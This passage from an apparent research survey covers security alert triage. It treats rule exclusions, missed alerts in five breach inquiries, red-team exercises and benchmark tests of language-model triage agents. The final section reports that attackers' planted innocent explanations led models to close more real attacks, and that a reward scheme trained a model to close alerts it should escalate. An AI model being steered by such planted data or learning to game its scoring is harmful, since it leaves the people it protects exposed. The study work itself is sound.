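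By contrast, Long and Evans had found that when maintainers reversed a structural change to a Sigma rule, they did so within about five days half the time. This figure leaves out changes that nobody reversed, so it has the same weakness as the record of same-day discoveries in Illinois.

The counts are approximate. To check the program, the paper's first author judged 120 changes by hand, without seeing the maintainers' comments. Of the changes that the program had counted as added exclusions, the author could decide 58 and agreed with the program on 48. The author could not decide on 27 of the 120 changes, and nobody else repeated the check. The maintainers' comments provide some independent support, since words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of the comments on added exclusions and 3% of those on unrelated changes.

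Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the rule from firing in the cases that would show whether the exclusion is still justified. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits the fact that withdrawals tend to come early, while the people involved still remember the change.

They also found that maintainers were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion from a rule when it was the collection's only rule for a type of attack. This evidence is weak because it rests on 71 exclusions, of which maintainers withdrew eight.

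### What the exclusions cost

Most exclusions concern programs and files, and their effect on security depends on what an intruder must do to match them. An intruder can match 64% of the 5,336 file paths and names in the Sigma exclusions without special rights, mostly by giving a program the right name. Another 33% refer to protected system folders, where an intruder first needs administrator rights.

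The 64% figure is probably an overstatement of the danger, because an exclusion can combine several conditions. The count treats each path or name separately, so an intruder who matches one may still not match another. The paper recommends starting a review with the 12% that are both easy to match and broad, such as those covering a whole folder.

A reasonable exclusion can stay in a detection rule after it has served its purpose, as happened with a rule about Windows shadow copies, the backups that Windows keeps on the same disk. The rule fires when a program loads a file used to manage these copies, which backup software does regularly and ransomware does just before it encrypts a computer. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded everything in the two "Program Files" folders, where most installed software lives. The rule includes a comment requesting that users replace the folders with the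 exact programs they need to exclude. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and every organisation that copies the rule unchanged also gets the exclusion.

Dhananjeyan and U limit their claim about the damage because they observed no attacker and no working SOC. They also cannot tell which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on what is normal in each network. They cite an experiment by Uetz and colleagues in which attackers could evade nearly half of a set of widely used SIEM rules in a real company network. The experiment shows that attackers can exploit gaps in rules, but not that intruders have used these exclusions.

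A SOC's own exclusions may also differ from Sigma's. Sigma's maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations, and their changes are public. A SOC engineer knows the network better and can write narrower exclusions, but works under pressure from a full queue, and few people outside the team see the changes.

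## Breach inquiries in which an alert was raised

A breach inquiry can identify real attacks that analysts dismissed, which can't be done from alert logs alone. The organisation already knows that it has lost data or control of its computers, so investigators go back through the records to find the first warning and what staff did about it.

Some inquiries establish what staff checked and concluded at the time. Others establish only that a tool raised an alert and the attack went ahead, which fits any of the four ways of losing a true alert. Five breaches illustrate the range:

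| Breach | The warning | How the organisation lost it | Patterns the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Library, 2023 | Software blocked suspicious activity and alerted the security manager | Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious and lifted the block | 2 and 3, probably 5 |
| Target, 2013 | A malware detection tool raised several alerts, and one team warned another | Staff evaluated the activity and decided that it could wait | None firmly, because nobody has published the reasons |
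| Neiman Marcus, 2013 | Malware left about 60,000 entries in a security log | Unknown, but most likely nobody read them individually | None firmly |
| SingHealth, 2018 | IT administrators noticed suspicious activity | Managers reported it late | None; the motives resemble those behind a strict criterion |
| Capita, 2023 | A tool raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes | Staff took 58 hours to isolate the computer | 3, but only after the late response |

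### A blocked intrusion and an empty search

The British Library, the United Kingdom's national library, has the clearest record of staff looking into a true alert and then standing down. In October 2023, the Rhysida ransomware gang copied about 600GB of its files and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. The British Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) gives this sequence:

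| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 October, 23:29 | An outsider is on the network |
| 23:32 | The outsider begins to move around it |
| Thursday 26 October, 00:21 | The monitoring system blocks suspicious activity |
| 01:15 | The IT security manager receives an alert |
| 07:00 | The matter goes to the IT infrastructure team |
| Later that day | The team resets the password and unblocks the account |
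| Saturday 28 October, 01:30 | 440GB of data leaves the network |
| 07:35 | An employee cannot get onto the network, and the Library discovers the attack |

Forensic advisers identified the first two events in a later analysis, so staff that night probably knew only what the monitoring system had blocked. The security manager still took the alert seriously, extending the block before it could expire and watching the activity log for any repeat. The manager also ran a vulnerability scan, which found nothing. The infrastructure team then analysed the logs in detail and found nothing "obviously malicious".

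Two teams worked on the alert over a night and part of the next day, so the case doesn't support the fourth pattern, in which people investigate less before closing. It does support the second and third. Staff treated the block as having stopped the activity, and they treated searches that found nothing as a reason to give the account back.

The block could only stop what happened after 00:21. By then, the outsider had been on the network for 52 minutes and moving around it for 49. Nobody could tell from the block alone whether the attack was over, because that depended on what the outsider had already done.

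The searches were also weaker tests than they seem. A vulnerability scan looks for known weaknesses, such as missing software updates. It would usually find nothing whether or not an intruder had logged in with a stolen password, so its result is little evidence either way. A log review is a better test, but it depends on what the logs contain, and the Library later concluded that its tools "were not able to completely monitor or protect our network".

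As an invented example, suppose that after the block an intruder and a harmless cause seemed equally likely, and that the log review and the night's monitoring would each have exposed half of all real intruders. If the two checks fail independently, two empty results reduce the chance of an intruder from 50% to 20%. If both rely on the same incomplete logs and miss the same intruders, the second result adds nothing, and the chance falls only to 33%. Even a 20% chance would be too high to justify reopening an account on a national library's network.

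The password reset suggests that staff had not ruled out a stolen password. Alerts can be lost because staff judge the activity harmless, or because they recognise a possible attack but believe it contained, and this case lies between the two. A reset locks out an intruder who has only that password, but not one who has taken a second account or installed another way in. The Library now advises an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of intrusion, because attackers can easily maintain their access.

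The British Library was also particularly vulnerable to password theft. The attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password, according to the *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

The fifth pattern, a verdict without a cause, probably applies too. The Library does not report that staff found out who had been using the account before they unblocked it. Asking the account's holder whether they had been working at half past eleven that night would have been a much stronger test than the scan. The timeline lists no such call, though it mentions other actions by the security manager.

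The British Library describes the review as its own account, adapted from internal investigations, so the review gives the staff's reasoning at second hand. The Library and its advisers believe but have not confirmed that the first intrusion was reconnaissance for the ransomware attack. They don't expect to learn for certain when the gang first got in, because it destroyed so much evidence.

In the later attack, the gang took over the Library's own administration tools and used them to make backup copies of 22 databases, which it then stole. In a log, that looks much like an administrator making backups, as with the night script. Nobody knows whether the gang did anything similar on the first night, but if it did, the logs might have looked innocent for the same reason.

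### An alert that Target decided could wait

The attack on Target, the US retail chain, is the most famous case of a missed alert. In late 2013, thieves got into its network with a refrigeration contractor's password and stole the details of 40 million payment cards and 70 million records of other personal information.

The fullest official account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote three months after Target announced the breach. They state that they relied on media reports and published expert analyses. Their main source on the alerts is a magazine article, *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014), for which Riley, Elgin and colleagues spoke to more than ten former employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the attack. The Senate analysis therefore doesn't independently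 confirm the article.

On 30 November, the thieves installed software to carry the card data out of Target's network. A detection tool from the security company FireEye raised an alert. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore saw it and warned the security operations centre in Minneapolis, which, according to Riley and colleagues, did not react. The thieves updated the software twice around midnight on 2 December, and each update set off another alert. Target's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

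Data began to leave Target on 2 December. The thieves collected 11GB over the next two weeks, continuing after the US Department of Justice contacted the company on 12 December.

Alahmadi and colleagues, like many others, wrote that Target's team in Minneapolis ignored the alert. But after the magazine article appeared, a Target spokeswoman told the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, that the team had "evaluated and acted upon" the activity and determined that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". The company had earlier declined to speculate before its investigation had finished, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*.

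If that is accurate, somebody read the alert and made a judgement. But that doesn't mean the team thought the activity was harmless. A team can decide that an alert doesn't need immediate attention because it looks like a false alarm or a minor infection, or because more urgent work is waiting. Only a team that took the alert for a false alarm would have judged the activity harmless. The statement also came from a company facing possible claims of negligence, which had a reason to say that it had evaluated the alert rather than ignored it.

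Nobody has published the team's reasons, though people have suggested several:

- The system may have raised so many alarms that staff took this one for a false positive. The Senate staff offer this as a possibility, without evidence that it happened.
- The tool was new. Target had begun installing it six months earlier, and a former employee told the Star Tribune that the company had not fully integrated it into its daily procedures. A consultant thought the team probably did not trust it yet. That would be distrust without the long run of false alarms that the cry-wolf theory requires.
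- The alert's name, "malware.binary", was generic, so it gave no clue that this malware was unusual.
- The thieves had disguised the software as a product of BMC Software, a company that makes tools for managing computer systems.

The BMC name used as a disguise could have reassured only an analyst who examined the file or the server, because the alert labeled the file as malware. No published account says that anyone examined either. An analyst who did could also have noticed the antivirus warning about the same server.

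The former employee put the Minneapolis centre's load at 10,000 to 50,000 alerts a day. Critics of Riley and colleagues emphasised such figures, but total volume matters less when colleagues have already singled out an alert. If Bangalore passed on one alert in 1,000, Minneapolis would have received 10 to 50 such warnings a day, few enough to read one by one. If Bangalore passed on a fifth of them, its warnings meant little. Nobody has published the rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the Minneapolis team overlooked a strong signal or a weak one.

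### Sixty thousand entries under a familiar name

Thieves also took card data from the payment registers of Neiman Marcus, a chain of luxury department stores, from July to October 2013. Their software set off about 60,000 alerts, but no inquiry has shown that anyone read one and dismissed it.

The detail comes from a forensic analysis by the consultancy Protiviti, made public in a Bloomberg story. *Neiman Marcus Hackers Set Off 60,000 Alerts in Data Heist*, reposted by the anonymous blog news303 (2014), gives the count as 59,746. It adds that staff may have taken the alerts for false positives from legitimate software, but that Protiviti did not specify why nobody investigated them. A repost is weak evidence of the original wording, though other news outlets confirm the main figures.

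The registers deleted the malware every day and the thieves reloaded it each time, so the alerts piled up. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Neiman Marcus missed 60,000 alerts about card hack*, a company spokeswoman said the alerts made up 1% or less of a daily log with tens of thousands of entries. Gizmodo reported that the thieves had also given their program nearly the same name as the official payment software.

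Over three and a half months, 59,746 entries come to about 560 a day. If that was 1% of the log, the log had about 56,000 entries a day, which agrees with the spokeswoman's description. But the percentage is a poor measure of how hard the attack was to find. Even if only one entry in a hundred came from the malware, someone who sorted the log by program name would find several hundred entries a day under one name that was nearly identical to the payment software's.

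The spokeswoman called them entries on "endpoint protection logs", the records of security software on individual machines. A log entry may never appear in an analyst's queue. If these entries never appeared there, the company had a detection problem, and no analyst made a mistake in triage. If they did appear, the volume may have helped the thieves. Hundreds of alerts a day for months look like the result of a badly written rule, and an analyst who closes one as known software will probably close the rest. That would be the first pattern, but it is a guess about what staff would have done.

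Target and Neiman Marcus had both switched off automatic responses to threats. Target's tool could delete malware, and Neiman Marcus's system could block suspicious programs, but Neiman Marcus had disabled blocking because it interfered with maintenance. Some security specialists defended the practice to the Star Tribune, saying that experts like to examine threats themselves. That preference is reasonable as long as someone does examine them. At the British Library, the automatic block worked, but staff later lifted it.

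### Suspicions that went no further

An organisation can also miss an attack that its staff already suspect. In 2018, attackers stole data from the patient database of SingHealth, a Singapore healthcare group. The government convened a Committee of Inquiry chaired by a retired senior judge, according to *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a release page from the digital ministry, MDDI. Because the committee took testimony from the staff involved, it could make findings about their motives.

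Administrators at IHiS, the company that ran SingHealth's IT systems, detected failed attempts to get into critical systems as early as 11 June 2018. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported from the hearings that IHiS's senior managers learned of the attackers' activities four weeks later, on the night of 9 July.

The committee praised some of the administrators for noticing the activity but found that they could not fully understand what it meant. They also had no framework for reporting incidents and did not know the relevant policies, according to the findings reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2019). The committee more directly blamed the manager in charge of responding to security incidents and SingHealth's information security officer. PortSwigger's *Inadequate staff training and cyber defenses were main cause of disastrous leak* quotes the committee's finding that the two "held mistaken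 understandings of what constituted a 'security incident'" and of when to report one.

The response manager also had reasons to wait, and *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated* (2019), from the Singapore news site Mothership, gives two of them. He expected more pressure on himself and his team once senior management knew, and he believed that a false alarm "would not reflect well in the eyes of the organisation".

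Neither reason required the manager to think the activity was harmless; being unsure was enough for him to delay. He weighed a wrong escalation by its consequences for him and his team, while the patients and the organisation would bear most of the harm from a miss. In signal detection terms, this leads to a strict criterion, meaning that he would need strong evidence before escalating.

Official testimony about the SingHealth breach supports the idea that fear of raising a false alarm can delay a report. It doesn't show how staff interpret an alert from a detection tool, because the first warnings came from administrators who noticed something odd in their own systems.

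The committee's finding about definitions also matters for triage. A manager whose definition of a security incident is too narrow can understand every warning and still report nothing. Better evidence would not have helped, because the mistake was in how the evidence was classified.

### An alert that waited 58 hours

Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include pension administration, lost the data of about 6.7 million people in March 2023. The regulator, the ICO, investigated for more than two years, and its *Penalty Notice* (2025) imposes fines of £14 million. The notice is the most detailed of the five records and describes a late response.

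At 07:52 on 22 March, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious script, probably from a compromised web page. At 08:00, Capita's detection tool raised an alert at the second-highest of four priority levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. At about 08:50, the system sent the SOC another message about a missed target. Staff isolated the computer at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert.

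By then the intruder no longer needed that computer. At 12:21 on the first day, a little over four hours after the alert, the intruder had logged in with an administrator account that controlled the whole network domain. The intruder began stealing data on 29 March, and two days later deployed ransomware and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

The Commissioner, who heads the regulator, attributes the delay mainly to the SOC. The SOC often had one analyst on a shift, although three would be typical for a company of Capita's size. From November 2022 to March 2023, it met its one-hour target for between 19% and 29% of alerts at this priority level.

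Capita argued that it had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. In the first three weeks of March, the daily number at this priority was about double the average of the previous six months. But the Commissioner rejected the explanation because the SOC had done worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts. Alert volume alone therefore does not explain Capita's performance, and one analyst per shift was probably too few even in a quiet month.

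Capita gave the Commissioner two further accounts of what had happened to the alert. In 2024, it said that it had not at first connected the script with QakBot, a well-known program for stealing passwords and opening the way to ransomware, and that it had escalated the alert on 24 March after the tool detected password theft. In 2025, it said that the tool had stopped the script immediately and that the SOC, unable to remove the laptop from the network at once, had raised a ticket for someone to do so.

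The first account could mean that an analyst read the alert on the first day and underrated it, and the second that staff relaxed because the tool had stopped the script. The Commissioner found that the accounts appeared to contradict each other and that the incident log did not clearly support the second. Neither account establishes what the analyst on duty thought, and the Commissioner did not find that anyone judged the alert harmless.

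A search that found nothing did play a part later. After isolating the computer, staff told its user to run a full antivirus scan. The scan found nothing on 28 March, and staff reconnected the computer but kept monitoring it. The scan could detect known malware still on that machine, but not where the intruder had gone in the meantime. Capita's written procedure for this kind of alert required analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the Commissioner could not establish whether anyone had done so.

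This case fits the third pattern, a search of the wrong place. It also involves the third way of losing an alert, because staff knew there had been malware but believed it was gone. On the same day, they noticed suspicious activity on three other devices and took those offline. In the Commissioner's view, the critical period had already passed, because isolating the first computer within four hours would probably have stopped the attack.

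### What the alert looked like beforehand

Readers of these cases already know which alert mattered. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes magazine journalists who wrote that the alarms "should have been impossible to miss". But the journalists also reported that Target's investigators found the alarms by going back through the logs after the Department of Justice had told them about the breach. Unlike the Minneapolis team, the investigators knew roughly what they were looking for.

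Within days, a contributor to Information Security Buzz's *Did Target's Security Blow It Or Just Get Blown Up* (2014) objected that the coverage lacked context on what a single alert means to a team guarding so large a network. The objection is fair, but it doesn't excuse the team. Whether a reasonable analyst would have escalated the alert depends on how it compared with the others that day, which neither the critics nor the defenders had seen.

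The forensic search at Neiman Marcus gives some indication of how obvious the company's alerts were. On 17 December 2013, MasterCard reported fraud on 122 cards whose common point of purchase might have been one of the company's stores. The company called in forensic investigators the next day. Kingston (2014), the company's chief information officer, testified to the US Senate that two separate firms searched the systems and that nobody identified a compromise before 2 January.

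These specialists had been told where to look and roughly when the cards had been used, and they still needed about two weeks. If 60,000 alerts had been as conspicuous as the headlines implied, the specialists should have found them sooner. They may instead have started with the payment registers, where the malware disappeared every day, and left the security log for later. Kingston also had an interest in showing the Senate that the intrusion was hard to detect. But his testimony is still a good reason not to treat the number of alerts as proof of negligence.

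There was a similar disagreement about the malware used against Target. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". The staff who missed the malware seem more at fault if the first description is right.

Inquiries can limit hindsight by judging staff against benchmarks that existed before the attack. In the Capita case, the Commissioner used the company's own one-hour target, its record over the preceding months, and the response times that 16 other providers advertised, which averaged just over an hour. His finding that the SOC responded too slowly would hold even if the alert had turned out to be harmless. He also thought the tool should have raised the alert to top priority once it detected QakBot and Cobalt Strike, a remote-control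 program that intruders often use. That view relies a little more on hindsight.

The British Library reports what the scan and the logs showed on 26 October separately from its later view that the activity was, "in hindsight", hostile reconnaissance. This lets readers consider what the staff should have concluded from the evidence they had at the time. The staff followed sensible steps and had reasons for what they did, but they misjudged how much weight to give the results.

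### The closures that no inquiry counts

Organisations investigate breaches but rarely investigate alerts that analysts closed correctly. An inquiry can therefore show that a closure was wrong, but not how often similar closures are wrong.

An inquiry that starts with a breach and works back to a closed alert finds an error nearly every time, even when almost all of the analyst's closures are correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a day, about 99.9% of them were. A team that learned only from such inquiries would greatly overestimate how often its closures are wrong.

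A dismissed alert is not necessarily the reason a breach succeeded. Suppose that each intrusion sets off ten alerts and that an analyst has a 25% chance of wrongly closing each one, independently of the others. The analyst would wrongly close at least one alert in 94% of intrusions, including nearly all those the SOC stops, so finding a dismissed alert after a breach would be unremarkable.

The same calculation shows that independent errors can't explain a long-running breach. An analyst with a 25% chance of missing each alert would miss all ten in about one in a million intrusions. When an attack sets off several alerts and still succeeds, the alerts must have been missed for a common reason. At Neiman Marcus, this could have been a familiar program name or a log that nobody read. At Capita, it was a lack of staff. At the British Library, a conclusion about one account on Thursday may have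 led staff to treat the matter as closed for two days. Breach inquiries are much better at identifying these causes than at measuring error rates.

Public inquiries also cover some kinds of breach more than others. All five here involved large organisations and the theft of personal or payment card data, which brings in regulators, banks or a government committee. The theft of designs from an engineering company may never lead to an inquiry, and the staff may never learn that they closed an alert about it. We also learn almost nothing about the seventh pattern from inquiries, because a rule that an engineer has silenced leaves no alert for investigators to find.

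The organisations under investigation also supply much of the evidence, and they have their own interests. Target preferred its response to be seen as a judgement rather than neglect, Neiman Marcus stressed the thieves' skill, and Capita changed its account while contesting a proposed penalty of £45 million. The most useful evidence of what staff thought is a record they made before anyone knew the outcome, such as the comment on a closed alert, but none of the five published accounts quotes one.

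### Exercises with a known answer

A red-team exercise can supply some of what inquiries lack. An organisation has testers, hired or in-house, behave like real intruders, often for weeks and without telling the analysts. The testers record what they did, when and on which machine, and the organisation later matches this log with its alerts. The activity behind those alerts differs from a real attack only in intent, so the organisation can count how many the analysts escalated, how many they closed and how many of the testers' actions raised no alert.

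A red-team exercise removes much of the selection problem, because it counts the attacks that analysts caught as well as those they missed. It also provides the comments that analysts wrote without knowing whether an alert came from an attack. Unlike the staged attacks in the Eindhoven experiment, a red team's attacks take place in the live environment, among real administrators and background noise.

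Hindsight can still affect how reviewers read the results. To reduce this effect, an organisation could mix the alerts the testers set off with ordinary closed alerts and ask a second analyst to judge them all, without saying which are which. If the second analyst also closes the testers' alerts, the evidence probably looked harmless, and more training for the first analyst may not help much.

Red-team exercises are a flawed way to study why analysts read alerts as harmless. An analyst who sees a hacking tool may suspect a test, and in an exercise that suspicion is correct, so "benign true positive" is the right label for the alert. A team that outside testers probe often, like the one at the Illinois supercomputing centre, has learned to explain alerts as tests, which could help a real intruder. An organisation can tell whether an analyst guessed or checked only by seeing whether they asked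 anybody to confirm the test.

A single exercise also provides less data than it seems to. Thirty alerts from one team of testers may amount to only a few separate decisions if an analyst explains the first alert and applies the same explanation to the rest. If analysts get three of ten separate decisions wrong, the observed miss rate is 30%, but with so few decisions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

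## Benchmark tests of language models triaging alerts

Researchers can collect far more decisions by testing a language model than by running a red-team exercise. They can give the model a thousand alerts whose causes they know, then change its instructions and give it the same alerts again. In recent tests, the share of real attacks that models missed ranged from none to nine in ten, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the tests were designed.

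### How a triage agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes a triage agent when another program carries out the searches that the text asks for and returns the results. For the night script, the process might run like this:

1. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of the searches it can request, and the alert, with the rule, server, account, time and encoded command.
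2. The model replies with a request, such as all alerts from the same server in the past 24 hours.
3. The program runs the search in the SIEM and adds the results to the text.
4. The model requests another search or returns a verdict with reasons. The program usually caps the number of searches.
5. The program closes the alert or passes it to an analyst.

The model can use only the alert, its instructions, its training and the results of its own searches. It can't ask the administrator about the script unless somebody has connected it to a chat or ticket system. If a search finds nothing, the program adds a line to record that, and the model may then try a different search or close the alert.

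### 1,247 replayed alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, recorded every search that language-model agents made while investigating alerts. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, uses four days of logs from a public research collection that marks which events belonged to an attack. They replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts. They sampled 1,247 of these alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless. Each investigation started with a single alert, and the agent had to find everything else itself.

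The model was GPT-4.1, in OpenAI's version of April 2025. The researchers tested it with five published ways of organising a model's work, running each once on every alert:

| Method | What the model does | Attacks missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 92.6% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 89.5% |
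| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 90.0% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 85.6% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, and revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 81.8% |
| Closing every alert | Nothing | 225 (100%) | 0 | 82.0% |

Some of these counts don't appear in the paper but follow from its totals and F1 scores. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were right.

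Direct-Prompt correctly classified 134 attacks and 1,021 harmless alerts, or 1,155 of 1,247. Its accuracy was almost 93%, yet it missed two in five attacks. Because most of the alerts were harmless, closing all of them unread would have been 82% accurate, slightly better than Chain-of-Verification.

The gap between Direct-Prompt and closing every alert shrinks further when attacks are rarer. With 5 attacks in 1,000 alerts, as in the earlier example, Direct-Prompt would be 99.7% accurate and closing everything would be 99.5% accurate. At the Illinois rate of 0.01%, closing everything would score higher, with 99.99% against 99.90%. Accuracy figures, including those from vendors, therefore mean little without the share of attacks in the test.

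Direct-Prompt escalated only one harmless alert in over a thousand, so the model may have missed attacks because its threshold for escalating was too high, not because it couldn't recognise them. A rough signal detection calculation gives a d' of 3.3, with the criterion 1.4 standard deviations above the midpoint. With the criterion at the midpoint, the same model would have caught about 95% of the attacks and escalated about 50 harmless alerts. These estimates depend heavily on the one harmless alert it escalated.

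ALERT-BENCH covers a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an intruder guessing the addresses of web pages and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a common website system. Of the remaining five, two came from an intruder gaining administrator rights.

Two Wazuh rules about rejected web requests produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have beaten all five methods by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest. The models didn't have this information, so the comparison between them is fair, but most of the score depends on how a model treats one kind of alert. A SOC like the one in Eindhoven, which filed failed attacks on internet-facing machines under false positives, might consider it correct to close some of these alerts.

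### After an empty search

The investigation records show a strong link between empty searches and missed attacks. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when no search returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

ReAct's searches returned no records for 70 attacks, and it closed 69 of them as harmless. Direct-Prompt's searches returned no records for 55 attacks, and it closed 44. When searches returned records, each method missed 47 attacks. ReAct therefore missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, and the whole difference came from investigations that found no records, although ReAct was allowed more searches.

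The model showed the third pattern, taking an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless. Across the five methods, it closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) came from the attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless. Among alerts closed after a search that found something, only about 9% were attacks.

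The model's searches came back empty in only about a third of the 602 misses. In the rest, it found some records and still called the alert harmless. Even in that third, the empty results may not have caused the closures, because some attack alerts may have been hard to judge as well as hard to find records for.

Tsegai and colleagues also found that the methods ran a similar total number of searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, but four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

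This resembles the fourth pattern, and these figures are grouped by verdict, unlike those for the Eindhoven interns. But most closed alerts were harmless, and harmless events may leave fewer related records to find. The figures still show that the methods had no safeguard requiring more evidence to close an alert.

### Asking the model to check itself

Self-review with Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and turning 79 correct ones into errors. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and turned 132 correct ones into errors.

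Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification made opposite errors. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its wrong escalations from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification often dismissed real attacks it had first identified, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had, like an analyst who rereads their own notes without looking anything up.

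Majority voting didn't help either. Self-Consistency caught fewer attacks than Direct-Prompt and used more than five times as much computation. Voting only corrects errors that vary between attempts, so it can't correct a tendency they all share.

The methods differed in which attacks they missed. All five caught the same 32 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed the same 26. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by at least one method would miss only those 26 attacks (12%), but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts and have to run five investigations per alert.

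### Attacks that leave the queue

A model can miss one alert without missing the attack, so *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted the attacks that had no alerts left after a model triaged the queue.

He built a simulator of a cloud company, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulation includes 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles the attacks, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Software first combines weak signals about the same person, machine or service into one alert. A model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and information about the accounts and machines involved.

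In the main experiment, the simulated company suffered 73 attacks over a day and a half, and the software detected 39 of them before any model was involved. The software raised 114 alerts, of which 49 were false and 59 showed the model an event from an attack that counted towards the score.

| Set-up | False alerts left per day (32.7 without a model) | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert, of 39 |
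|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap model | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 |
| Flash-lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals going straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 4, with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 |

The two models working without limits closed about 90% of the false alerts. They closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed them an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks dropped out of the queue. The model with search tools lost fewer attacks but left almost three times as many false alerts for analysts to read.

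Canale found no answer that cited an event missing from the alert, and on real attacks, more than half of the events the models cited belonged to the attack. So the models often had the relevant events but interpreted them as harmless. When attackers planted innocent explanations in the data, the models closed even more real attacks as harmless.

Local knowledge helped flash-lite, as it helps human analysts. Without records of who owns which account and device, the share of all attacks still flagged after its triage fell from 30% to 21%.

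The exact loss rates probably don't carry over to a real SOC. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. Its logs are also unusually complete, which made the models' job easier. Canale ran Gemini 4 at low reasoning effort, and more effort might have reduced the losses. He was also testing a design he had proposed himself, so the many unflattering results count in the paper's favour.

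### Training a model to close

Canale also trained a model for triage. He started with Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download and modify, and fine-tuned it on labelled alerts to reproduce the right answers. He then applied reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

To see how training affected the model's handling of unfamiliar attacks, he left ten attack types out of the training data and tested the model on 83 alerts from those types. The fine-tuned model wrongly closed 36% of them. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 43% to 86% across six runs. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered the share to 13%.

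The scoring may explain part of this:

| Alert | Model closes it | Model sends it for review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +1 | 0 |
| Attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and escalating it earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. Under this scoring, a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as a wrong escalation. A team that considers it 20 times as bad should escalate any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being an attack. A model trained on these points learns to close alerts that such a team would want to see.

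Canale couldn't confirm this explanation. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results in two runs, in which the model closed 43% and 70% of unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% without the larger penalty. The model also had little to learn from in training, because in most groups of sampled answers, every answer got the same score.

In a separate run, he trained the model on every attack type in the test, and reinforcement learning cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. A team that tested only on attack types the model had trained on could therefore have concluded that the method made triage safer.

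### Why another test scored 98%

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on SIABench, a benchmark for security investigations that the paper introduced. In the triage part, models had to label each alert in two sets of network alerts as a true or false positive.

| Model | True alerts recognised, of 50 | Harmless alerts recognised, of 50 | Accuracy, first set | True alerts recognised, of 5 | Harmless alerts recognised, of 30 | Accuracy, second set |
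|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 98% | 4 | 30 | 97.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 46 | 96% | 4 | 27 | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 89% | 4 | 26 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 75% | 4 | 14 | 51.4% |
| Closing every alert | 0 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 30 | 85.7% |

The biggest difference from ALERT-BENCH is probably that the researchers supplied the evidence, while in ALERT-BENCH the model had to find it as well as judge it. Each alert came with a file of about 10,000 network packets, including the traffic that had triggered it. The model still had to examine the file with analysis tools, but it could not search the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

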